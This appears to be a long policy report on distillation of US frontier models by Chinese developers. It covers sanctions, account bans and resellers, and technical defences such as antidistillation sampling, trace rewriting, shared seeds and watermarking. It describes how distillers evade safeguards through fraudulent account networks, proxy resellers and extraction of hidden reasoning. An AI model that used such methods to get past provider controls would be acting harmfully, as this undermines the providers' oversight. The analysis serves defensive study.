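The US government would begin by putting DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List. This would have a limited effect, because listed companies can rent computing power abroad, and some Chinese technology companies have set up new subsidiaries within weeks of a listing. The president would then use emergency economic powers to bar American cloud companies from renting computing power to the listed developers for training. The order would also allow sanctions on individual executives and researchers, and on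 the resellers. If the companies carried on distilling, the government would bar them, and any company they owned at least half of, from almost all business with Americans.

The first stage has already had a partial test. The Commerce Department put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025 because of its work for China's military. Anthropic says Zhipu still distilled Claude in mid-2026. This wasn't a fair test of deterrence, though, because Zhipu would have been on the list whether or not it distilled Claude.

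A penalty deters distillation only if a company can avoid it by stopping. Suppose a company gains $B$ from distilling and a penalty would cost it $C$. Let $p$ be the chance of the penalty if it distils and $q$ the chance if it does not. The threat works only if

$$(p-q)\,C > B$$

In an invented example, $B$ is 10 and $C$ is 100. If the company has a 30% chance of a penalty when it distils and none when it doesn't, distilling adds 30 to its expected losses, which is more than $B$, so it should stop. If it would have a 25% chance of the same penalty even if it didn't distil, because Washington regards it as a military supplier or a strategic rival, distilling adds only 5 to its expected losses and is still worthwhile.

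The November chip rule probably weakens deterrence because it threatens Chinese companies' overseas computing power whether or not they distil. Moonshot's expected delay suggests that losing this power would seriously harm a company, so the threat could be a strong deterrent if the government reserved it for distillers. Officials could restore some of the incentive by granting licences more readily to companies that had stopped distilling. They would need to know that a company had stopped, which is difficult when it buys access through resellers.

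Sokhansanj wants the government to focus on fraudulent access by helping providers find fake accounts, letting them share information, and prosecuting people who evade bans. He accepts that sanctions could be used, but thinks they work better as punishment or foreign policy than as a way to stop distillation. He worries most about a new property right in a model's answers, which could spread from cases against Chinese companies to private lawsuits against any competitor. Before the government goes further, he wants its AI testing centre, CAISI, to study how much distillation adds to dangerous abilities and whether existing open models could supply the same help.

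Fedasiuk supports sanctions for "industrial-scale fraud" but would leave distillation itself alone, since the whole industry uses it and anyone who can read a model's answers can turn them into training data. He and Sokhansanj would both draw the line at deception, and they disagree mostly about how useful sanctions are. The House bill goes further and would also cover a foreign customer who registers openly but breaks the provider's terms.

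That difference matters little for a Chinese developer using Claude, because Anthropic doesn't sell access in China and the developer can hardly query the model directly without misrepresenting who or where it is. It matters much more for open developers in countries where the providers do business. A rule against fraud would leave those developers free to distil until a provider noticed and closed the account, and it wouldn't cover text that is already public.

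### China's reply

China rejects the accusation. In April its embassy in Washington called the White House's claims "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. Fudan University's article makes the Chinese case in more detail, though it comes from academics and isn't an official statement. It argues that distillation is an accepted technique that Western researchers used first, in models such as Vicuna, and that people call it theft only when Chinese companies do it. It also accuses American developers of a double standard, since they trained their models on other people's work without permission.

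The article is right that distillation is a standard technique, and Kratsios's memorandum says much the same. The charge of a double standard also has some force against anyone who wants providers to own their models' answers. But the article repeats the allegation about fraudulent accounts without answering it, and those accounts are the basis of the strongest legal claim. The article also makes a poor comparison with Cursor, an American coding company that built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 without saying so at first. Moonshot had published that model's parameters for others to use, so Cursor did not need to deceive anyone to get them.

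Beijing has also threatened to retaliate. China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026) reported on 27 July that China had responded to Bessent's threat of sanctions with a warning. In September, China spoke of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026). In Just Security's view, action against American AI companies would do little damage because they sell so little in China. Restricting exports of critical minerals would do more, because the United States can separate hardly any heavy rare earths itself.

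Concern about China's reaction has already influenced American decisions. The government nearly put DeepSeek on the Entity List in 2026 for helping China's military and intelligence services. *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026) reports that the White House held back before Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping to avoid raising tensions. Helping a foreign military is a more serious charge than breaking an American company's terms of service, so DeepSeek has some reason to doubt that Washington would list it for distillation alone.

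## What happens when firms cut off accounts, countries and their best models?

A provider can turn a customer away without going to a court or Congress. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI closed tens of thousands of accounts that they linked to distillation, and by November their defences had probably slowed at least two Chinese developers. But by December many of the developers they shut out were going to Google instead.

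### From usage limits to whole countries

The mildest control is a rate limit, which caps how much one account can use in a given time. It does little against a developer with thousands of accounts. In the campaign Anthropic attributed to Alibaba in June 2026, accounts averaged about 1,150 exchanges over 45 days, or 26 a day. A programmer with a coding agent can exceed that in a morning. Many of the accounts probably didn't last the full 45 days, so the active ones would have been busier, but even ten times as many exchanges would look normal for a small software company.

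Anthropic now sets tighter limits on accounts that keep trying to extract Claude's hidden reasoning, according to 许's article *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Since 24 September 2026, Anthropic has also charged for requests that its most accurate safeguards block, so repeated attempts cost money even when they fail.

The next step is to close the account. OpenAI closes entire networks of linked accounts, totalling thousands or tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's November description of its defences. Anyone who breaks or circumvents the company's rules and safeguards may lose access under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November.

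Identity checks are meant to keep banned users from coming back. In February Anthropic said it had tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which people had exploited most often to set up fraudulent accounts. *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news outlet 机器之心, reports that OpenAI began in early November to limit how many paid accounts could share a device or payment card, and that under its new policies intermediaries need its approval to provide access to its models.

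Providers also exclude whole countries. OpenAI had never officially supported China, and in July 2024 it began blocking API traffic from there and other unsupported places. In September 2025 Anthropic, citing national security, extended its exclusion to any company majority-owned by firms from China or another unsupported country, wherever it operates. Google doesn't offer its models in mainland China either.

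These exclusions depend on where a company comes from, regardless of how it uses the models' outputs. Open developers in the United States can still buy access, and some train on the outputs. Lambert writes in *The distillation panic* (Interconnects) that the Olmo models were trained on outputs from a mix of open and closed models, and that using closed APIs this way has always been a grey area.

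Excluding a country can also make distillers harder to find. Many people in China want Claude or GPT for ordinary work, and since they can't buy access directly, some go to proxy resellers, where they share accounts with distillers. A provider that sold openly in China would see these people as separate, mostly harmless customers.

### Why a campaign is hard to spot

Anthropic has published an approximation of a prompt that distillers used. In it, the user tells Claude that it is an expert data analyst and asks for insights based on real data, with complete and transparent reasoning. Any consultant might write the same thing. Anthropic became suspicious because variations of the prompt arrived tens of thousands of times, from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. A provider has to compare accounts to notice this. DeepSeek's accounts, for example, sent identical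 patterns of requests at coordinated times and shared payment methods.

Proxy resellers make the comparison much harder, because they spread requests over many accounts and mix distillers' requests with those of ordinary customers. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. In a case from Anthropic's September report, a single account served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. SCSP points out that using a reseller doesn't prove that a customer is distilling.

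Even an accurate detector will flag many honest accounts if distillers are rare. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 25,000 belong to distillers (roughly the size of Alibaba's alleged network), and its detector catches 90% of those. If the detector also wrongly flags 1% of honest accounts, it will flag 22,500 distiller accounts and almost 100,000 honest ones, so fewer than one in five flagged accounts will belong to a distiller. With an error rate of 0.1%, the share rises to about 69%, but the provider would still be closing about 10,000 honest accounts. The inputs other than the 25,000 are invented for illustration.

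Anthropic reports an error rate below 0.1% for the system that blocks attempts to extract Claude's reasoning. That system evaluates individual requests, and wrongly blocking one does much less harm than wrongly closing an account. A provider can therefore block requests on weaker evidence than it needs for a ban.

Some honest users may already have lost their accounts. On 8 November many people complained on social media that OpenAI had closed theirs, sometimes without an email. According to an article in 机器之心, most of them had resold or shared access, or had bought subscriptions through countries where they are cheaper. But some said that only they had used their accounts, and one group had used the free version just to read research papers. They lost saved prompts and half-finished projects. OpenAI had not explained the closures when the article appeared, so distillation may not have been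 the reason.

### What a ban costs a distiller

Resellers replace the accounts they lose. In May 2026 Anthropic banned a platform that gave life scientists in excluded countries access to Claude, and worked with partners to take down the networks behind it. According to Anthropic's September report, the operator was back within days and within weeks was using subscriptions registered under new identities.

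Bans still make distillation more expensive. If a replacement account costs $c$ and delivers $n$ exchanges before the provider closes it, replacing accounts adds $c/n$ to the price of each exchange. A $10 account adds less than a cent per exchange if it lasts for 1,150 exchanges, the Alibaba average, but 20 cents if the provider closes it after 50. The speed of a ban therefore matters more than the number of bans, and Anthropic says it has closed some accounts less than two hours after an attack began. OpenAI's weekly totals are harder to interpret, because many closures could mean that its detection is good or that distillers can easily open new accounts.

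The amount of text that distillers obtain is a better measure. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on 12 October, reports early evidence suggesting that the company's new methods had reduced this amount by about 90 to 99 percent. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) describes the reduction more narrowly, as a fall in "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers". So the figure may not apply to Claude's ordinary answers, which anyone with an account can still read. Anthropic also can't count what it fails to detect. Much of the reduction probably came from protecting the reasoning, not from closing accounts.

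Even a cut of this size might leave enough exchanges to be useful. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges between May and July had fallen by 90 to 99 percent, the company would still have had 1.5 million to 15 million, far more than the 10,000 examples Raoof and colleagues used to start training a small model on agentic tasks. Such a cut would hurt developers that use Claude in bulk, for example to clean up huge amounts of text, more than those that want a few good examples of a new skill.

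### From Claude to GPT to Gemini

Chinese developers have changed which company's models they distill most at least twice since the summer. Anthropic's largest counts are from May to July, when several of them were using Claude heavily. By October, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had become the top target, The Information reported. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Reuters report of 26 November that Moonshot had begun using Google's and Meta's models because OpenAI's and Anthropic's had become harder to copy. A week later, The Information reported that Gemini had become the top target, citing people with direct knowledge of the matter (*Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down*).

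Google noticed a sharp rise in suspicious demand for its Gemini 4 models and began banning accounts, according to *Chinese AI Firms Are Now Distilling Google's Gemini 4* (Faisal, 2026), a small technology site's summary of a report by The Information. Google had not commented publicly.

The crackdowns are probably not the only reason for these moves. Distillers tend to switch to new models anyway, as MiniMax did with Claude, and Reuters' source on Moonshot said Google's and Meta's latest releases were attractive substitutes.

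When a company bans a developer from distilling its model, the developer loses only the difference in value between that model and the next best one it can still use. Suppose Claude's answers are worth 10 to a developer, GPT's 9, Gemini's 8 and the best open model's 5. If only Anthropic bans the developer, the developer loses 1. If OpenAI does too, the developer loses another 1. If Google then joins them, the developer loses 3 more, which is more than it lost from the first two bans combined. A developer might get more from several models than from the best one alone, but as long as the leading models are about equally good, one lenient provider can undo most of the effect of the others' bans.

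Providers also have a financial reason to be lenient, because distillers pay for what they use. Anthropic says it has turned down a meaningful amount of revenue, on trillions of tokens, by refusing distillers. A provider that does nothing keeps the money from its own distillers and may also gain what its rivals turn away, while all closed providers share the harm from a stronger open competitor. According to 许, Anthropic acknowledged that industry incentives often favor doing nothing, and urged other developers and platforms to build defences too, since distillers could otherwise move to a less protected model.

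By April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, which they had founded with Microsoft in 2023 (Urwin, 2026, *America's Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft*). If Anthropic identifies a network of fraudulent accounts, Google can look for the same network on its own systems before much traffic has moved there. The companies limited what they shared because they were worried about antitrust law. The information also helps only if a provider wants to act on it. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a paper from the think tank IAPS, calls the industry's defences "necessary, but insufficient" and argues for government action as well.

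Changing teacher models seems to have set the Chinese developers back somewhat. A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the safeguards had slowed its work. Zhipu missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, and one of Reuters' two sources on the delay said tougher safeguards were partly to blame. The developers' gains from Gemini have also been limited so far, according to Faisal.

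This is the most direct evidence yet that blocking distillation slows open models, because it concerns leading developers and, in Zhipu's case, a particular release. The evidence is still thin, because it comes from anonymous sources, none of whom said how many weeks the safeguards had delayed the developers. The reports also cover only a couple of months, too short a period to tell whether the developers will catch up once they have learned to use new teacher models. The cause of any further delays will be hard to identify, because the new American rule on overseas computing power could by itself push GLM-5.5 into 2027.

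### Conversations bought second-hand

A developer can also get a closed model's answers without sending it any questions. Resellers handle both sides of their customers' conversations, so they can keep copies and sell them. Anthropic says SenseTime bought such transcripts. Martindale thinks direct campaigns may be simple enough to stop, but calls this trade "an elusive vector".

Buying transcripts from a reseller is hard to detect because the traffic is ordinary. A student asks for help with an essay, or a programmer asks Claude to fix some code, and neither knows that the transcript will end up in a training set. The buyer never contacts the provider. If the provider finds the reseller, it can stop future recordings by closing the reseller's accounts, but the buyer keeps the old ones. The buyer can't choose the questions, which is a drawback for a developer that wants to improve one skill,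 but real requests from working programmers are good material for training a coding model.

Resellers are probably the best place to interrupt this trade. OpenAI targets them by requiring intermediaries to get its approval, but enforcing that rule depends on finding the ones that don't ask. Unauthorised resale also happens on large companies' platforms. By 30 November, 8 OpenAI models and 18 Gemini models had disappeared from the international version of a marketplace run by Baidu, one of China's largest internet companies, after OpenAI and Google indicated that they had not authorised the listings.

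Anthropic has also made recorded transcripts less useful to distillers. When Claude works through a task in several steps, the customer's software receives Claude's hidden reasoning in encrypted form and sends it back with the next request. According to Anthropic's help pages, its newest models can read that reasoning only if the request comes from the account that created it or a linked one. Distillers therefore can't easily continue a banned account's transcripts from a new account, but they can still read the visible answers.

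### Keeping the best models back

The surest way to stop developers from training on a model's answers is not to sell them access to the model. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos model to the partners in Project Glasswing, a group that includes Apple, Nvidia, Google and Amazon Web Services, saying that Mythos was unusually good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. OpenAI was planning a similarly limited release of a cybersecurity product. Such limits also defend against distillation, though neither company presented them that way, because a provider can get to know a few dozen large customers and monitor how they use the model.

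Some evidence suggests that distillers have had less access to Anthropic's strongest models. Anthropic's September report describes misuse cases from an eight-month period, and only one, a distillation case, involved Mythos or Fable, a strong model sold more widely than Mythos. But Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable, so they can't be used to estimate how often distillers reached either model. The White House has accused Moonshot of using Fable to build Kimi K3. If that is right, putting Fable on general sale was enough to give a determined developer access to it.

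When Mythos and Fable came under threat of export controls, many commentators predicted that restricted releases would end large-scale distillation by Chinese companies. Interconnected disagreed. It expected a temporary setback for the independent laboratories that had come to rely on distillation, and a smaller one for laboratories inside large technology companies. It argued that China's shortage of good training data is a market problem, much easier to solve than, for example, building its own advanced chip-making machines, because Chinese suppliers will appear if demand for such data grows.

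Withholding a firm's best model also becomes less effective over time. The firm can still use that model to train the cheaper ones it sells, much as Google distils large Gemini models into Flash. Distillers can then copy some of the same abilities from the cheaper models a few months later.

A delay could still help, because a model's advantage as a teacher may last only months, as Lambert expected of Claude Opus 4.6. If Anthropic had held that model back for those months, distillers would have missed the period when its answers were most useful to them, unless another provider released an equally good model in the meantime.

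Withholding models would also distort measurements of the open-closed gap, which exclude closed models that aren't on public sale. If closed firms stopped selling their strongest models, the measured gap would shrink, even if open models were falling further behind the best models in existence.

The main argument against withholding a model is that it hurts the firm and its honest customers. Banning distillers loses the firm only their payments, though Anthropic already considers that a meaningful amount. Withholding a model also loses the firm the payments of every honest customer, which it needs to help pay for training the next one. Those customers lose access to the model, including companies outside the chosen group that would have used Mythos to find flaws in their own software. If only one firm withheld its best model, it would probably lose many of these customers to its rivals, and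 distillers could go to the same rivals.

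## Can a provider spoil its answers as training data, or trace them afterwards?

A provider can make its model's text less useful for training, but this usually makes it less useful to readers too. The most common measure is to hide or summarise the model's reasoning. Researchers have tested subtler measures, some of which ruined small student models without lowering the teacher's accuracy, but no provider is known to use them. A provider can also plant a watermark in its answers and look for it later in a suspected student model. Finding the watermark may help justify a penalty, but it can't recall a model people have already downloaded.

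### Hiding the reasoning

Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in early 2025, returned its full reasoning to customers. With Claude 4, according to Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, a separate model began to summarise the reasoning, and customers who needed the full text had to ask the sales team. Claude 5 and later models return no reasoning unless the customer asks for a summary.

OpenAI shows only summaries of its o-series models' reasoning, as Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) note in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* Google's Gemini models also return summaries. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* compares summaries from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and describes Claude's as the most concise and GPT-5 mini's as the wordiest.

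The Frontier Model Forum calls reasoning traces a prime target for distillers. In *Answer-then-Edit*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) give a rough idea of how much a student model loses without them. They trained one copy of Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, on a teacher's full traces and another on condensed versions that listed only the main steps and the answer. On GSM8K, a test of school-level word problems, the first copy scored 66% and the second 44%. On MMLU-Pro, a harder test covering many subjects, they scored 30% and 18%. The condensed versions deliberately left out the details a student would need to repeat the method. An ordinary summary is meant to keep the key ideas, so training on summaries would probably lower the student's scores less.

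Honest users also lose a way to debug their prompts. When Claude gives a developer's software a wrong answer, the developer can use the reasoning to find out which instruction the model misread. AWS's *Extended thinking*, the guide for customers who use Claude through Amazon's cloud, says the first few lines of the reasoning are more detailed than the rest because the detail helps people improve their prompts.

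Hiding a model's reasoning protects the provider only as long as distillers can't get at it, and Anthropic said in September 2026 that four Chinese companies had obtained Claude's hidden reasoning. Even when the reasoning stays hidden, a distiller has the final answers. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's document, Anthropic counts a distillation attempt as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 transcripts and makes the student model actually better at high-risk work such as coding, hacking or biology.

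### Choosing words that teach badly

A provider that wants to keep showing its model's reasoning can try to make the text harmful to learn from. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this while the model is writing. At each position the model usually has several acceptable ways to continue, and the method favors the ones that would badly teach a student model trained on the text.

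The provider doesn't know which model a distiller will train, so it uses a small open model, the proxy student, as a stand-in. It gives the proxy a set of worked problems and measures its loss $\ell$, which is high when the proxy predicts the solutions badly. It then computes the gradient $g = \nabla \ell(\theta_P)$, the direction of change in the proxy's parameters $\theta_P$ that raises the loss fastest, which it has to do only once. Next it makes two copies of the proxy. It shifts one copy's parameters a tiny step $\varepsilon$ in that direction, which makes the copy slightly worse at the problems, and shifts the other's by the same amount in the opposite direction, which makes it slightly better.

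Before the teacher writes a token, both copies compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary. If $x$ is the text so far, the estimated harm of a token $v$ is

$$\hat\Delta(v) = \frac{\log p(v \mid x;\, \theta_P + \varepsilon g) - \log p(v \mid x;\, \theta_P - \varepsilon g)}{2\varepsilon}$$

The result is positive when the worse copy gives the token a higher probability than the better copy does. Training on such a token moves a student towards the worse copy, so it should make the student worse at the problems.

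The obvious way to measure the harm would be to train the proxy briefly on each candidate token and test it again. But a vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens, and the provider would have to repeat the experiment for every one of them at every position. Savani and colleagues avoid this with a piece of calculus. When a small training step on $v$ changes the proxy's loss, the change is proportional to

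$$\big\langle \nabla \ell(\theta_P),\ \nabla \log p(v \mid x;\, \theta_P) \big\rangle$$

This is also the rate at which $\log p(v)$ changes as the parameters move along $g$. The two copies measure this rate, so running each once gives an estimate for every token in the vocabulary.

The teacher then picks its next token with probability

$$P(v) \propto \exp\!\Big(\frac{\log p_T(v \mid x)}{\tau} + \lambda\, \hat\Delta(v)\Big)$$

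where $p_T$ is the teacher's own probability, $\tau$ is the temperature and $\lambda$ is the weight on harming the student. If $\lambda$ is zero, the teacher writes as usual.

Suppose the teacher is calculating the price of a $40 coat after a 25% discount. It can correctly subtract $10 or multiply by 0.75, but adding would be wrong. The probabilities and harm estimates in this example are invented, and the temperature is 1.

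| Next word | Teacher's probability | Estimated harm | Probability with λ = 0.5 | Probability with λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Subtract" | 60% | −1 | 35% | 2% |
| "Multiply" | 38% | 1 | 60% | 71% |
| "Add" | 2% | 2 | 5% | 27% |

At the smaller weight, the teacher mostly swaps one correct method for another, which hardly affects the reader, but at the larger weight it starts with a mistake more than a quarter of the time.

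Savani and colleagues found the same trade-off in practice. Their teacher was the 7-billion-parameter R1 student, the proxy was a Qwen model and the distiller's student was Llama-3.2-3B. The method therefore had to work on a model from a different family than the proxy. On GSM8K, when the teacher's accuracy fell from 90% to 89%, the student's fell from 65% to 56%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many subjects, the teacher's score fell 4 points from 72%, and the student's fell from 52% to as low as 40%.

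Lowering the teacher's accuracy by one point took nine points off the student's, but the student still gained from distillation. To bring the student down to the score it had without distillation, Savani and colleagues had to let the teacher's accuracy fall to about 70%. No company could sell a model that had become 20 points worse at school arithmetic. The method also roughly doubled the computation needed to write each answer, although a smaller proxy would reduce this.

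Li and colleagues also found that, at a strong setting, the method left stray tokens, incoherent structure and grammatical errors in the traces. They had a version of ChatGPT rate how natural the text was, and its ratings fell by 27% to 47%, depending on the test.

### Rewriting the reasoning after the answer

Two methods from 2026 avoid the damage to accuracy by rewriting the reasoning only after the teacher model has finished, while keeping the final answer correct.

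In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), Ma, Yeoh and colleagues had another language model rewrite each trace according to an instruction. They had a language model propose candidate instructions and scored each one by how far it lowered the accuracy of several proxy students. The teacher was again the 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. With the best instruction, the students, of 1 to 3 billion parameters, scored below 20% on both GSM8K and MATH, a set of competition problems. The largest reduction in accuracy was 61.3%.

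The teacher's accuracy rose by about 3% on GSM8K and 22% on MATH because the model that rewrote its traces also corrected its mistakes. That model was gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model many times the size of the teacher. A leading provider could not count on the same gain, because it has no much stronger model to correct its best one. It would also have to pay to rewrite every trace.

Li and colleagues' method works in three stages. A small model reduces the trace to a skeleton that lists the main steps and how they depend on each other. A simple program then merges neighbouring steps into larger blocks. Finally, the teacher turns the skeleton back into prose, in a dense and indirect style that leaves out much of the intermediate working. The idea comes from research on human learning, which suggests that pupils learn less when a badly organised explanation uses up their attention.

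The table compares this method with antidistillation sampling and with DOGe, an earlier approach that retrains the teacher's final layer to make its text harder to learn from. All the students are copies of Llama-3.2-3B, and the figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Method | GSM8K: teacher | GSM8K: student | MATH: teacher | MATH: student | MMLU-Pro: teacher | MMLU-Pro: student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
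| None | 90.7 | 66.3 | 73.2 | 15.7 | 50.8 | 30.1 |
| Antidistillation sampling | 71.7 | 28.4 | 56.5 | 10.1 | 33.8 | 19.4 |
| DOGe | 91.8 | 61.9 | 73.5 | 15.1 | 50.3 | 24.3 |
| Answer-then-Edit | 90.7 | 19.0 | 73.2 | 8.7 | 50.8 | 9.0 |

Answer-then-Edit harmed the student most, and it could not lower the teacher's accuracy because it copies the answer unchanged. ChatGPT's ratings of how natural the text was fell by at most 6.2%. Producing an answer took about twice as much processing as usual.

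Those ratings don't show that honest users still get what they need. A trace can read smoothly and still be useless for checking how the model reached its answer, and the method is designed to remove the explicit steps that such a check requires. A customer who cares only about the answer loses nothing, but would also lose nothing if the provider hid the reasoning completely.

This limits what these methods would add for Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, which already withhold the full traces. Spoiling the traces could let them show customers more reasoning than they do now, or give some protection if distillers obtained the hidden text. It would do little to protect the final answer.

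Work on such methods continues. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) looks for changes that a distiller would find hard to detect. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (November 2026) changes the style of the reasoning traces, because earlier research had found that student models improve at reasoning largely by copying a teacher's style.

### Giving different accounts the same random numbers

Another approach, described in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026), leaves the text alone and exploits distillers' use of many accounts. It builds on the randomness in a model's answers. The software uses a random number to choose each token from the possible ones, and all these numbers come from a starting value called a seed. Given the same question and the same seed, the model writes the same answer.

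Under this method, the provider sorts questions into groups by meaning. It sets the seed based on the group and how many questions the account has already asked in it. A customer's second and third questions about discounts get different seeds, so the answers vary as they normally would. But every account's third question about discounts gets the same seed. A distiller who asks similar questions from 50 accounts therefore gets 50 similar answers, and a student model learns little from them after the first.

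Diao and colleagues also worked out how much this should matter. If a distiller has $K$ accounts and each asks $T$ questions, the gap between the student's performance on its training examples and on new ones normally shrinks in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{KT}}$$

If the distiller's questions fall into only $N$ groups, the gap shrinks in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{NT}}$$

plus some further error. For example, a distiller with 100 accounts whose questions fall into 25 groups would have a gap about twice as large, since $\sqrt{100/25} = 2$. With questions in a single group, it would be ten times as large. These are upper limits on the gap, so the actual effect may be smaller.

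The test used a much bigger teacher than the other studies, Alibaba's open Qwen3.5 with 397 billion parameters. The teacher answered ten differently worded versions of each question in sets of mathematics and programming questions. In the protected condition, similar questions shared a seed 70% of the time, to imitate a provider that sorts questions imperfectly. HumanEval is a set of short programming problems.

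| Test and student | Before distillation | Normal answers | Protected answers | Share of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 43.6 | 73.4 | 62.7 | 36% |
| GSM8K, DeepSeek-Math-7B | 23.7 | 73.2 | 60.1 | 26% |
| MATH, Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5 | 28.2 | 22.5 | 39% |
| MATH, DeepSeek-Math-7B | 6.2 | 32.7 | 27.6 | 19% |
| HumanEval, Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7 | 72.0 | 65.2 | 44% |

The students kept between 56% and 81% of the gains they would otherwise have made, even though the experiment favored the method. The distiller asked every question ten times, and Diao and colleagues accept that the effect weakens as a distiller's questions cover more subjects. The method would probably work best against campaigns in which many accounts send variations on one prompt, like the one Anthropic described. A developer that collects millions of varied programming tasks would be less affected.

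The method's main advantage is that a customer with one account gets answers of the same quality and variety as before. It would inconvenience people with an honest reason to ask similar questions from many accounts, such as researchers running a large evaluation. Diao and colleagues suggest that providers give these users separate access.

### Why students need what readers need

*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) tested nine simple measures that change a finished answer before the customer sees it. The teacher was Qwen3-14B, and the student was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which could already solve many of the problems. Each student trained on 10,000 answers to mathematics, programming and general questions. The table shows the strongest version of each kind of measure, and the last column shows what an honest user would get from the teacher.

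| Measure | Student: mathematics (MATH-500) | Student: programming (HumanEval+) | Student: conversation (MT-Bench, out of 10) | Teacher: mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 91.5 | 8.20 | 78.4 |
| Heavy paraphrasing | 69.4 | 90.2 | 8.41 | 72.2 |
| Wrong answers to 30% of questions | 66.6 | 93.9 | 7.63 | 60.0 |
| Cutting answers off at 512 tokens | 64.4 | 93.3 | 8.10 | 68.2 |
| Removing the working | 31.4 | 93.9 | 7.74 | 12.6 |

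In mathematics, every measure in the table hurt honest users more than the student model. When the provider deliberately gave wrong answers to 30% of questions, the accuracy of the answers users received fell by 18 points, while the student model's accuracy fell by about one point. The only measure that made the student model much worse was removing the working from the answers, which also made the teacher model nearly useless.

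The teacher's fall to 12.6% is strange, because deleting the working after the model has finished should leave the final answer as accurate as before. Perhaps the teacher had to answer without reasoning, or the deletion often damaged the answer. Either way, the student was probably learning from mostly wrong answers, so its score of 31.4% overstates the effect of hiding the reasoning but keeping the answers correct, as Anthropic and OpenAI do.

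Jiang's explanation for the general failure is that a student model learns from the same good responses that customers pay for, by learning how they follow from the questions. If a mathematician asks for a proof and the provider's model leaves out the difficult step, a student can't learn that step, but the mathematician can't use the proof either. If the model includes the step in different words, the mathematician is satisfied and the student still learns it. To hurt only the student, a provider has to find something that is necessary for training but not for reading.

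Two differences between the studies may reconcile this with the large effects of trace rewriting. Jiang's paraphraser was told to keep the meaning, while Li and colleagues' method removes and tangles steps, so readers who want those steps lose them too. Jiang's student had also already learned to follow instructions and solve mathematics problems, and could rely on that training when the new examples were poor. The Llama students in the other studies were base models, which depended much more on the teacher's examples. The leading open developers are closer to Jiang's case, since they start with strong models of their own. However, Ma and colleagues report that more capable students lost more from the traces Ma's team rewrote, and Jiang tested only one pair of models, both from Alibaba.

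The programming results are the most worrying for providers. No measure lowered the student's programming score by more than 2.5 points, and some versions raised it slightly. A working function shows how to solve the problem, so a student can learn from the code even without an explanation. MiniMax and Alibaba mostly wanted Claude's help with coding and agentic work. However, Jiang's test used short functions, and long agentic tasks may depend more on reasoning. In Raoof and colleagues' experiments with such tasks, the students trained by the closed teacher, whose reasoning was hidden, performed worst.

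These defences look weaker against distillers who adapt to them or train their students further, according to later work, including that of Libon and colleagues and *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*. The published figures therefore probably overstate the protection.

A provider could spoil only the answers it sends to accounts it suspects. Diao and colleagues describe several earlier systems that watch an account's questions and start altering the answers when the pattern looks suspicious. Targeting suspected accounts makes it more practical to use methods that greatly reduce accuracy. If a provider wrongly suspects 0.1% of honest accounts and gives them answers that are 20 points less accurate, honest users lose only 0.02 points on average. But a few of them would get much worse answers without knowing why. The approach also depends on spotting distillers'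 accounts, which is hard when resellers mix their requests with other people's.

### What providers have put into use

Most public evidence of such measures, other than hiding reasoning and restricting token probabilities, concerns Anthropic. Part of the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool, leaked in 2026, and Libon and colleagues describe two defences that the leak exposed. One summarises the reasoning that Claude writes between the steps of a task. The other quietly adds made-up tools to Claude's list of available tools. The made-up tools are presumably meant to contaminate recordings of these sessions, so that a student model trained on them learns to call tools that don't exist.

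Anthropic's safeguards also make Claude Fable 5 refuse many questions about cybersecurity outright. According to *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, they reportedly stopped a rival developer that wanted to use Fable to improve its own model's hacking skills. A refusal gives a student model nothing to imitate, but it also denies help to honest security engineers, so a provider can reasonably do this only in a few dangerous subjects where it would want to limit access anyway.

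### Finding a teacher's mark in a student

Tracing is meant to detect distillation afterwards, not prevent it. The provider puts a hidden pattern, called a watermark, into its model's text and later checks whether a suspected student reproduces it. Some researchers call a similar mark a fingerprint, but others use that word only for a mark in the model itself.

In one common kind of watermark, a secret key marks half of the vocabulary as "green", often a different half at each position, and the provider makes its model slightly more likely to choose green tokens. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens. A student model trained on watermarked text picks up some of the same preference. Diao and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sander and colleagues, who called watermarked text "radioactive" because they could detect the signal in a student even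 when only a small part of its training data was watermarked.

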